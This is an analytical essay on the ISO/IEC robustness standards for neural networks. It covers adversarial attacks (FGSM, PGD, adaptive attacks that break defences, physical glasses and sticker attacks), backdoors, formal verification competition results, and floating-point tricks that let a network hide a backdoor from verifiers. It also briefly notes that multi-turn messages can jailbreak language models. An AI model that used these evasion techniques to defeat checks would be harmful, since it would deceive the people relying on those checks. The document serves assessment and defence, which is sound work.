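Developers must document the intended domain and whether they are assessing in-domain or OOD robustness. The domain determines which of the two a test assesses. For example, if a developer narrows the domain to speech in quiet rooms, background speech becomes an OOD condition, even though the network and recordings are unchanged. Readers therefore need the domain description to interpret a claim of "in-domain robustness".

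Another of ISO/IEC's examples involves no unusual input at all. The intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, but in use 80 per cent are male and 20 per cent female. Suppose the recogniser gets 95 per cent of words right for men and 88 per cent for women, and that everyone speaks the same number of words. Its accuracy is 91.5 per cent in the intended domain and 93.6 per cent in the new conditions, so performance improves. If 80 per cent of the speakers were female, it would fall to 89.4 per cent. In general, for a share q of male speakers,

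change in accuracy = (q − 0.5) × (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)

If new speakers resemble the men and women in the test, an assessor can calculate accuracy for any mix of the two without making a new recording, and it can't fall below 88 per cent, the figure for women alone. Testing one new dialect doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy on another.

The example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, where ISO/IEC classes measurements on separate parts of the domain as an analysis of performance rather than robustness. The figures for men and women would therefore count as performance, yet ISO/IEC calls the 80/20 result "a robustness concern" even though it follows entirely from those figures.

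Changed proportions are also hard to notice in use, because each recording is ordinary on its own. A monitor would have to compare the mix of recordings in a batch with the expected mix.

The draft's rule for performance drops adds to the confusion. Under this rule, the assessor compares performance on in-domain and out-of-domain data, but the examples just before it are random noise and adversarial examples, which are both in-domain under ISO/IEC's own scheme. The rule makes sense only if "in-domain" there means normal and "out-of-domain" means abnormal.

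### Where attacks fit

ISO/IEC classifies adversarial robustness as a form of in-domain robustness. The same subclause then describes distribution-shift robustness, which is how well a model performs on data distributed differently from its training data. Under the draft's definitions, that belongs with OOD robustness. The examples of shift include reduced image clarity, so a developer testing blurred photographs could report the result as either in-domain or OOD robustness.

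The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 (2020) divides robustness differently. Wang and colleagues explain that it separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, which concerns differences between development data and the data encountered in operation. Tamponi and colleagues find a similar division in the research literature between adversarial robustness and natural robustness, which is also called distribution shift.

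The German specification asks who or what caused the change, and ISO/IEC asks where the changed input lies. An assessor needs both answers, as the speech recogniser shows:

| | Inside the intended domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody chose the change to cause an error | Speech with a television in the background | Austrian German |
| An attacker chose it | A recording altered slightly so that the system transcribes different words | An ultrasonic command that people can't hear |

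ISO/IEC places adversarial robustness under in-domain robustness, which leaves no obvious place for the bottom right-hand cell, attacks that use out-of-domain inputs. Such attacks do occur. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of others. If the intended domain consists of live human faces, many of these inputs were outside it.

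It may also be impossible to tell from the input what caused a change. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 cases that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal perturbation. Blur from an attacker can look like blur from a bad camera, but the attacker can keep adjusting it until it fools the detector.

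The two published parts draw less of a distinction. In Part 2, ISO/IEC writes that conditions can "naturally or adversarially change in the domain", but both of its examples are natural: a patient who lies slightly differently in each scan and a self-driving car in changing weather. Once someone has chosen a region of inputs, the cause of a change makes no difference to a proof, because the proof covers every input in the region. But the choice of region does depend on the cause, since camera noise and a deliberate attack call for different limits.

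Part 1's annex on data perturbation mixes attacks and natural changes without comment. Its image examples are mostly changes caused by cameras and weather, while its sound examples are changes made by attackers. In the main text, ISO/IEC mentions adversarial examples that "explore hypothetic domain extremes". This is misleading, because an adversarial example is usually very close to an ordinary input. For example, the altered toy image in the first section had four mid-grey pixels, like the original.

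ISO/IEC also suggests in Part 1 that if a test detects such a failure, the system can signal a problem when the pattern associated with it appears again. This could work for one known pattern but is a poor general defence. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and later work showing that detecting them is as hard as classifying them correctly.

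### FGSM and PGD

The draft of Part 3 ends with a two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness. The first sentence says that an assessor can calculate the misclassification rate of input samples under a fixed maximum perturbation. The second lists ways to create the perturbation, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). It also lists "trace variation analysis", which comes from mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal computations) and isn't a standard way of producing attacks. The draft cites no source for any of these methods. Both sentences use "can", so neither contains a requirement.

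FGSM, which Goodfellow and co-authors introduced, takes a single step. It uses the loss L, a number that rises as the network's output gets further from the correct answer, and the loss's gradient, which shows how L responds to a small change in each pixel:

x' = x + epsilon × sign(gradient of L at x)

The sign is +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the full epsilon in whichever direction increases the loss. In the toy image, the top pixels darken and the bottom ones brighten. With an epsilon of 0.03, FGSM produces exactly the altered image in the first section. FGSM is fast because it calculates the gradient only once.

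Its weakness is that it assumes the gradient at x remains a good guide all the way to x'. Suppose a network has one input, and the correct class leads by

lead(x) = |x − 0.1| − 0.05

Two ReLU units are enough to compute this. At x = 0 the lead is 0.05, and it falls as x increases, so FGSM with an epsilon of 0.2 moves x to 0.2, where the lead is 0.05 again and the attack fails. The network is wrong for every x between 0.05 and 0.15, but FGSM skips that whole interval.

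PGD takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = project(x_t + alpha × sign(gradient of L at x_t))

Alpha is the step size. If a step changes a pixel too much, "Project" resets that pixel to the nearest permitted value, so the image stays within epsilon of the original. With steps of 0.04, PGD moves x to 0.04 and then to 0.08, where the lead is −0.03 and the network is wrong.

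PGD can fail too. Suppose that the lead is instead

lead(x) = 0.05 − ReLU(x − 0.1)

The network is now wrong whenever x exceeds 0.15. But the lead is flat around x = 0, so the gradient there is zero and PGD never moves. The usual remedy is to start from a random point in the ball. A quarter of the starting points between −0.2 and 0.2 lie above 0.1, and PGD finds the failure from any of them. With ten random starts, the chance that all of them miss it is about 6 per cent. An image network has thousands of inputs and can have flat regions in many places, some created by the defence that the assessor is testing.

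### Why a weak attack gives a good score

A stronger attack would lower a network's score, so the choice of attack can decide whether the network passes. Suppose FGSM makes a network misclassify 30 per cent of the test images and PGD 55 per cent. If the developer's limit is 40 per cent, the network passes with FGSM and fails with PGD. The draft permits either attack, so a developer who puts less effort into the test gets a better result.

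This has happened repeatedly in research. Croce and Hein responded in 2020 with AutoAttack, the program behind RobustBench's scores. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and one uses random search and needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published networks. In all but one case, the accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

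Because developers can tune a network to AutoAttack too, researchers also use adaptive attacks, which they build for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Vassilev and colleagues cite Tramèr and co-authors, who circumvented 13 defences in this way. In 2024 Jie Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues attacked a newer defence that combines predictions made at several image resolutions. Its accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 62 per cent to below 15. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues circumvented 12 defences for language models in much the same way.

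Tamponi and colleagues report that when developers train a network on adversarial examples made from low-quality data, tests with weaker attacks such as PGD can overestimate its robustness.

The draft's "fixed maximum input perturbation" also has to be stated with the norm used to measure it. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image changes by one grey level, the change has a size of 1 in the maximum norm but 224 in the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares). An assessor should report the norm, the maximum perturbation (epsilon), the number and size of the steps, the number of random starts, and any attempt to adapt the attack to the network's defences. It would also help to report the error rate before the attack, since a misclassification rate of 30 per cent under attack shows a smaller effect if the network already got 25 per cent of the unaltered images wrong.

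### The missing threat model

Even a strong attack answers only one question about security. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and the draft of Part 3 doesn't ask for one. FGSM and PGD bring in assumptions of their own, which may not suit the product. Suppose the passport gate also compares each face with the passport photograph, and an impostor is carrying someone else's passport:

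| | A typical PGD test | An impostor at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong answer | A match with one particular photograph |
| Knowledge | The architecture and all the weights | Probably neither |
| Control | Every pixel, by up to epsilon | Face, glasses and clothing, by any amount that a guard would accept |
| Attempts | As many runs as the tester can afford | A few before a guard comes over |

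The PGD test is much too severe in most respects, because an impostor cannot adjust individual pixels inside the camera. But it is too lenient in one respect, because a pair of glasses changes some pixels by far more than a typical epsilon. Vassilev and colleagues describe glasses frames with a printed pattern that lets the wearer evade face recognition or impersonate another person. A network could therefore do badly on the PGD test but resist the glasses, or the reverse.

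Physical attacks also combine two of the error rates from the start of this section. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign chooses the sticker, but the weather and the approaching car determine the light and angle. The attacker's best result is

the maximum, over every sticker s, of P(f(view of the sign with s) ≠ y)

The maximum is now outside the probability, because one sticker has to work for many views. Suppose sticker A works only in the morning and sticker B only in the afternoon, with equal traffic in both. An attacker who could swap stickers for each car would always succeed, but one who has to leave a sticker in place would succeed on half the cars.

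Keeping the weights secret makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and observe the outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute network, attack it with a method such as PGD, and try the resulting images on the real system. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series defines "white-box" and "black-box" as ways a tester derives the tests, so anyone writing a report should specify which meaning they are using.

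### How NIST classifies attacks

Vassilev and colleagues start from the attacker. They classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems such as classifiers they list six capabilities:

- control of training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs in use
- control of the source code
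- the ability to query the model
- control, or lack of control, over the labels of training samples

FGSM and PGD are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished network. Measuring the misclassification rate under small perturbations could easily miss other classes of attack in the taxonomy. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the network errs whenever a chosen pattern appears, such as a small yellow square. The network can still pass every test that doesn't include the pattern. In an energy-latency attack, the inputs make the network use more time or power, so it may give the right answer too late. Both attacks could prevent a system from maintaining its performance "under any circumstances". European developers have a further reason to consider them, because Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers cybersecurity as well as robustness.

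A draft of the new edition is open for comment until 18 December 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) keeps the arrangement by stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge. It refers throughout to "SI systems", where SI stands for "super intelligence". NIST (2026) announced on 9 November that the draft focuses on agentic systems and has a new index of attacks on them.

The taxonomy can't replace the ISO/IEC series. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as those caused by Austrian German or winter hats. They also don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, so developers have to choose their own threshold. But their categories would fit easily into the draft of Part 3, which already requires developers to document the intended domain and the atypical circumstances they are testing. ISO/IEC could also require developers to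 document the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and to use these to justify their choice of attack.

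## What verification research can prove, and how far the standards lie from it

Even when an attack fails, a stronger one may succeed, but a proof rules out every attack within the input region it covers, whatever the attacker knows. Whether a developer can get a proof depends on the network, the region and the time available.

### The verification competition

The best evidence on what verification research can prove comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition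 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances on 467 networks. Most time limits are between 20 seconds and 20 minutes.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in 2026. It settled 3,164 instances (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 92 per cent. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT and NeuralSAT settled 79 and 78 per cent. As in 2025, the best tools combined fast bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

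The winner's results vary widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters in the largest network | Instances | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
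| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarized traffic sign classifiers | 1.8 million | 45 | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying ACAS Xu has become much faster. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within two minutes each, and alpha-beta-CROWN often takes about two seconds.

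The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the transformers, but in some of its instances only a single pixel can change. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of binarized networks, which Part 2 presents as convenient for exact methods. However, at least 36 of those properties were false, so at most nine could have been proved.

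The overall figure of 94 per cent depends on the choice of instances, so it does not measure the share of ordinary queries that a verifier can settle. Almost a third of the instances concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and without them the winner's share falls to 91 per cent. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, however, the proposers removed images that a basic method could already verify, so the remaining ones are harder than average. Developers also choose the settings for their own tools, and Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to reduce this tuning.

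An assessor without that expertise might do better to look at SuperSimple, which one of the organisers entered as a deliberately basic tool. It runs a PGD attack followed by two standard kinds of bound propagation, with no branch and bound. It settled 46 per cent of the instances.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the label. Ladner and colleagues report it for six networks trained with state-of-the-art methods that make proofs easier. They ran the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

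| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

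At 8/255, the better network has a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent, while the best network on RobustBench in 2024 kept 74 per cent accuracy under attack at the same setting. The gap does not come from the verifier alone, because the figures are for different networks and training a network to be easy to verify makes it less accurate. A developer who wants proofs at 8/255 would have to accept a network that mislabels about 43 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, an error rate too high for most products.

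Certified accuracy is also a lower limit, because some of the undecided images may be stable. At 2/255, the standard network's true figure is between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent, and the wide network's is between 60.3 and 74.6. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, despite its lower certified accuracy. More computing time might show which is more robust, but the 2,994 queries that ran out of time across all six networks had already used about 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

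### Randomised smoothing

Another way to get a guarantee is to change the classifier. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and runs the original network on all of them. The label with the most votes is the output. The program and the original network together form a new, smoothed classifier:

g(x) = the label that f gives most often to x + noise

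The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation sigma. Suppose that f gives a noisy copy the winning label with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g then gives the same label to every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = sigma × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ gives the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a given point, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point for a given share. For example, about 97.7 per cent of the area lies to the left of 2, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

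The formula comes from working out the worst case. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d. The vote falls fastest if all the copies with other labels lie beyond a flat boundary straight ahead. The winning label's share then falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d / sigma)

This reaches one half when d equals R. No network can have a worse arrangement, so the argument requires no knowledge of the weights.

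Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, sigma is 0.25, and 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "car". The true probability could be a little below 99 per cent, so the program calculates a lower limit with 99.9 per cent confidence, here about 97.6 per cent. Φ⁻¹(0.976) is 1.98, which gives a radius of 0.49. Using 99 per cent directly would give 0.58 and overstate the guarantee. Even if all 1,000 copies were labelled "car", the radius would be only 0.62, because a sample of that size can't show that the probability is any closer to 1.

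Within a Euclidean radius of 0.49, an attacker can change one colour value in one pixel by almost half its range. If the attacker instead spreads the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by only about a third of a grey level.

The main advantage of smoothing is that it scales to large networks, because it only requires running the network as usual. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 67 per cent clean accuracy. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised these figures to 71 and about 83 per cent by removing noise from the noisy copies of each image before classifying them.

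The guarantee is probabilistic because the limit on p comes from a sample. At 99.9 per cent confidence, up to about ten certificates in 10,000 could be based on too high a limit. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so a manufacturer can't use it without shipping the voting, which requires running the network many times per image. The vote can still pick the wrong label by chance when two labels are nearly tied.

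The December 2025 draft of Part 3 does not mention randomised smoothing, and the method fits none of the draft's five approaches. The nearest is reliability engineering, which concerns random perturbations, whereas smoothing uses random samples to support a claim about the worst perturbation within a radius. The draft's statement that statistical approaches "are not sound" is too simple, because smoothing's chance of error is known and adjustable.

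### How "proved" can be wrong

A method that is sound in theory can still give a false proof if the program that implements it has a bug. This is a verifier's most dangerous error, because a user who sees "proved" has no reason to check further.

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so guessing "proved" raises a tool's expected score whenever the guess has more than about a 94 per cent chance of being right. One entrant, SobolBox, comes close to guessing in this way. It searches for the largest and smallest outputs by sampling and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox reported 115 properties as proved and received no penalties. A good competition record therefore does not show that a tool is sound.

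The penalty also applies only if somebody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed the images for which they could find adversarial examples, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably also have got full marks. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

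Two other benchmarks test soundness directly. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles into networks, using a construction much like the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Its designer knows which 50 puzzles have a solution and which 50 do not. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. Even alpha-beta-CROWN, whose developers proposed SoundnessBench, received one penalty on it.

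Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track. The totals count false proofs together with counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check, so they don't show how many proofs were false. One tool, Agate, received 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

### Rounding errors

Rounding can make a proof wrong even if the program has no bugs, because the order of additions can change a sum. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which is 1 in exact arithmetic. A computer using the common 64-bit floating-point format may return 0 if it does the addition before the subtraction.

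Suppose a network contains this sum and outputs "car" if the result is above 0.5. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic proves "car", but the network outputs "airplane" on a computer that adds first. Zombori and colleagues used a similar trick in 2021 to hide a backdoor from a complete verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* extends the idea with networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier in the study, including those that safely rounded the limits they calculated. Such rounding protects a proof about the exact function, but the deployed network computes a slightly different function.

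These networks were built to deceive, and an honest developer's network is much less likely to contain such a sum. The risk is greatest when a property holds only narrowly, or when the assessor doesn't trust whoever supplied the network. Keeping the hardware the same may not remove the risk because, as *TAO* (2025) explains, scheduling on a graphics processor can change the order of additions from one run to the next. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows the computation and takes engineering work.

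One response is to verify the program code with its actual arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven general software verifiers on 912 such problems with known answers, allowing 900 seconds for each. Only 970 of the 6,384 runs gave a verdict, and 213 of those verdicts were wrong, which is 3 per cent of all runs but 22 per cent of verdicts. Ten of the wrong verdicts were false reports of safety, all from one tool, PeSCo, and the rest were false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 verdicts, all of them correct.

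Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Take the two-input network from the section on formal methods, which passes if y exceeds 0.5. At a radius of 0.24999, its lowest y is 0.50002, so the property holds. If a judge accepts counterexamples that miss the limit by up to 0.0001, one tool can "refute" the property while another correctly proves it. Earlier competitions had this problem because their rules accepted such near misses. In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample in one fixed version of the software that runs the network. A near miss in the output still earned points, but it could no longer overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in such borderline cases still depends on that software.

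### Proof certificates

A verifier can also output a certificate, a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the two-input network with a radius of 0.2, the certificate would list the three cases that the SMT solver ruled out in the section on formal methods and give, for each case, a sum of inequalities that contradicts it. If h1 is off, for example, x1 + x2 can't exceed 0, but adding x1 ≥ 0.8 and x2 ≥ 0.3 gives x1 + x2 ≥ 1.1.

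The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each sum is right. It needs only addition and multiplication, which it can do with exact fractions. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like this one. Checking the weights is quick, even when finding them takes hours.

Isac and co-authors added certificates of this kind to the verifier Marabou in 2022. Such certificates would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, because nobody would have to trust or even read the code that an AI wrote. VNN-COMP doesn't require them yet, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

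A certificate for a hard query can be very large, because the query can split into a huge number of cases and each needs its own entry. A certificate in exact arithmetic also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. The checker has to be simpler than the verifier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* avoids the usual method of checking software proofs because that method relies on running other verifiers, which could also be wrong.

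*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites two other remedies: a certifier whose developers formally verified its code, and a MILP method that accounts for rounding.

### What Part 2 leaves out

The competition broadly supports both ISO/IEC's claim that formal methods apply to all types of networks and its warning about scale, because an assessor who runs a verifier on a particular product may get no answer.

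In the clause of Part 2 that sets out the properties and their criteria, ISO/IEC requires nothing about four matters that can decide the result:

- **Soundness.** The clause doesn't ask for evidence that the tool's proofs are correct. A report based on SobolBox could look the same as one based on a sound verifier.
- **Numerical precision.** The clause doesn't ask which arithmetic the proof assumes. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC points to guidance in Part 2 on moving a network to new arithmetic, but a verifier's own rounding is a separate problem.
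- **Time limits.** On the same 200 TinyImageNet instances, with the same limit of 100 seconds, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 139 properties and PyRAT 75. A longer limit could raise both figures.
- **The number of inputs.** The clause sets no minimum number. If an assessor proves stability for 66 of 100 randomly chosen images, the share for all such images could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 75 per cent. With 10,000 images, the margin is about one point either way.

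The gap matters most when a buyer compares two networks. Part 2 requires comparisons to use the same task, domain and objective, but not the same verifier or time limit. A supplier could therefore make its network look more robust by using a better verifier or running it for longer. Even with identical settings, the comparison can mislead, as it does with the wide and standard CIFAR-10 networks. A fair report would give the share of cases left undecided as well as the share proved robust.

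After analysing 15 standards and the research literature, Wang and colleagues still listed standardised certification processes among the field's needs in 2024. Part 2 had been in force for less than a year at that point, but these omissions suggest that it only partly meets that need.

### What research leaves out

In another respect, the standards are ahead of the research. ISO/IEC wants developers to describe a domain of use by attributes such as the angle of a face or the weather. About a third of the competition's main benchmarks test image networks against small changes to each pixel. A hospital with a proof that the detector withstands changes of up to 2/255 per pixel still doesn't know whether it works on images from another X-ray machine.

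The MetaRoom benchmark shows how hard it is to verify robustness to changes in attributes rather than pixels. Each property requires the label to stay the same when a camera in a room moves or turns slightly, by about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six. The example in Part 2 allows rotations of up to 5 degrees, which is 20,000 times as large.

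MetaRoom's properties also give each pixel its own range, so they include combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce. A counterexample may therefore be an impossible image. A proof is still useful because the ranges also include all the possible images.

Researchers have covered wider domains when the network has few inputs. In the cersyve benchmark, the property must hold in every state of a simulated machine, such as every combination of position and speed. The networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 12 instances. Another benchmark joins a digit classifier to a generative model that slants the digits. Six tools settled all 72 of its instances, but slanting a digit is a much simpler change than adding rain to a road scene.

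A developer can currently prove a narrow property of a fairly large network or a broad property of a small one. For most camera images, nobody can yet prove that a network meets one of Part 2's criteria over a whole domain that a customer would recognise.

### The case for a method-neutral standard

There is a good argument for leaving tools and limits out of Part 2. ISO and IEC take years to revise a standard, while the competition changes its benchmarks every year. A tool that didn't exist at the start of 2026 came second that July. If the standard had included the limits of 2023, it might now excuse developers from proofs they could easily get.

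Part 2's examples support this argument. It names CROWN among its methods, and a version of CROWN is now part of the deliberately basic SuperSimple. If the standard had required CROWN, assessors would have to use a tool that leaves many solvable queries undecided. The general parts have aged better. The list of properties is open-ended, so an assessor can add a new kind without waiting for a revision, and the definition of stability doesn't depend on the method used to prove it.

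A standard can stay neutral about methods and still require evidence about whichever method the assessor chose. It could require the assessor to report the verifier's name and version, the arithmetic it assumed, the time limit, how the inputs were selected, and how many results were undecided. It could also require a certificate where the tool can produce one. These requirements would not favour a particular tool, and they would still make sense after today's leading tool is obsolete.

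## Whether the standards can apply to language and generative models

The criteria in Part 2 can remain valid when tools change, but they still depend on the kind of network under test. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Four assumptions of the series are hard to apply to such a model: that the domain has limits, that an assessor can measure the distance between two inputs, that somebody knows the right output, and that the same input always produces the same output.

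Suppose an insurer uses one language model for two jobs. It sorts customers' letters into "claim", "complaint" and "other", and it drafts the replies.

### Limits and distances for text

In the 2022 draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC gives English sentences as an example of an unbounded domain, then suggests maximum sentence length as an attribute for describing a domain of texts. Limiting the length of the whole input makes the domain finite. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads at most 1,024 at a time, so it can receive about 10^4,814 different inputs. Far more images can be made from a single 224 by 224 photograph by changing each pixel by at most one grey level (the number has about 24,000 digits), so the number of possible inputs does not explain why text is harder than images.

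Length is a poor description of what the model is for, because a limit of 300 words admits poems, computer code and strings of random words as well as the insurer's letters. The insurer could add attributes such as language and subject, since ISO/IEC accepts non-numerical attributes. A person or another program would then have to judge whether each letter belongs to the domain, and their judgments would sometimes differ.

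Measuring the distance between two texts is a bigger problem. "I want to cancel" and "I don't want to cancel" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. "Please end my policy" means the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it. Counting changed words would therefore place the first sentence closer to its opposite than to its paraphrase.

Language models convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a verifier can check all the points in a ball around it. Almost none of these points correspond to a real token, so a proof over the ball is valid but useful only for any real tokens inside it. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) raises the same difficulty for methods that add random noise, explaining that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for tokens because they come from a fixed vocabulary.

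### Expected answers and repeated answers

According to the draft of Part 2, a stability criterion relies on knowing the expected output in advance. The insurer knows this for sorting, because a letter of complaint should get the label "complaint" with or without a spelling mistake. Two good replies to that letter, though, could differ in every sentence. The insurer has to choose a feature that every good reply shares, such as the correct deadline for an appeal, and write a check for it. The property becomes

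check(x, f(x)) = pass for every x in D

where f(x) is the reply to letter x. This is a workable property, but it covers only what the check covers. A reply with the right deadline could still insult the customer.

Most language models also choose tokens partly at random, so the same letter can get different answers. Suppose the model labels a certain kind of letter "complaint" 90 per cent of the time and "claim" 10 per cent. Two runs on the same letter will then give different labels 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who added typing errors and compared single runs would see about 18 per cent of the labels change, even if the errors had no effect.

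The insurer could make the model always choose the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness. Alternatively, it could state the property in terms of probabilities:

|P(pass | x') − P(pass | x)| ≤ tau

This is closer to what Part 2 calls sensitivity than to stability, and testing it takes several runs per letter.

A conversation adds another complication because each answer becomes part of the next input. A series of harmless-looking messages can lead the model to give an answer it would have refused if asked for it directly. This resembles a reachability property, with the customer as the environment, but nobody has a mathematical model of what customers will write next.

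### What researchers have proved about transformers

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage. Products are the main difficulty in verifying self-attention, and the paper's method computes tighter bounds on them.

If p and q both lie between 0 and 1, then p × q can't exceed p, and it can't exceed q either. When p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the product is 0.09. The first limit is 0.9 and the second is 0.1, so the choice matters a great deal. An earlier leading method always used the same one. The smaller of the two is always better, but it isn't a linear function:

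min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q)

Liu and colleagues exploit the ReLU in this formula, because verifiers already have good linear limits for ReLUs. ReLU(p − q) is never less than a × (p − q) for any a between 0 and 1, so

p × q ≤ (1 − a) × p + a × q

The program adjusts *a* separately for each product, much as training adjusts weights, and stops when it finds a proof or reaches its limit on attempts.

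Liu and colleagues tested ten models that label reviews as positive or negative. Eight were standard transformers with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. In each of 1,400 tasks, the embedding of one word could move within a ball, and the program looked for the largest radius at which it could prove that the label would not change. On one-layer models it did little better than the earlier method. Its radius was up to 3.6 times the earlier method's on six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. A larger radius still protects against a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies inside the ball.

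The standard models in this experiment used a simplified normalisation step that leaves out the variance. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, explains that the full step is hard for ordinary verifiers because they bound one operation at a time and add up the worst cases. For example, if the point (x, y) is within a distance of 1 from zero, x² + y² is at most 1, but a verifier that bounds the two squares separately gets 1 + 1 = 2. In GPT-2 small, which uses 768 numbers per token, bounding the variance in this way overestimates its second-order change by a factor of 767.

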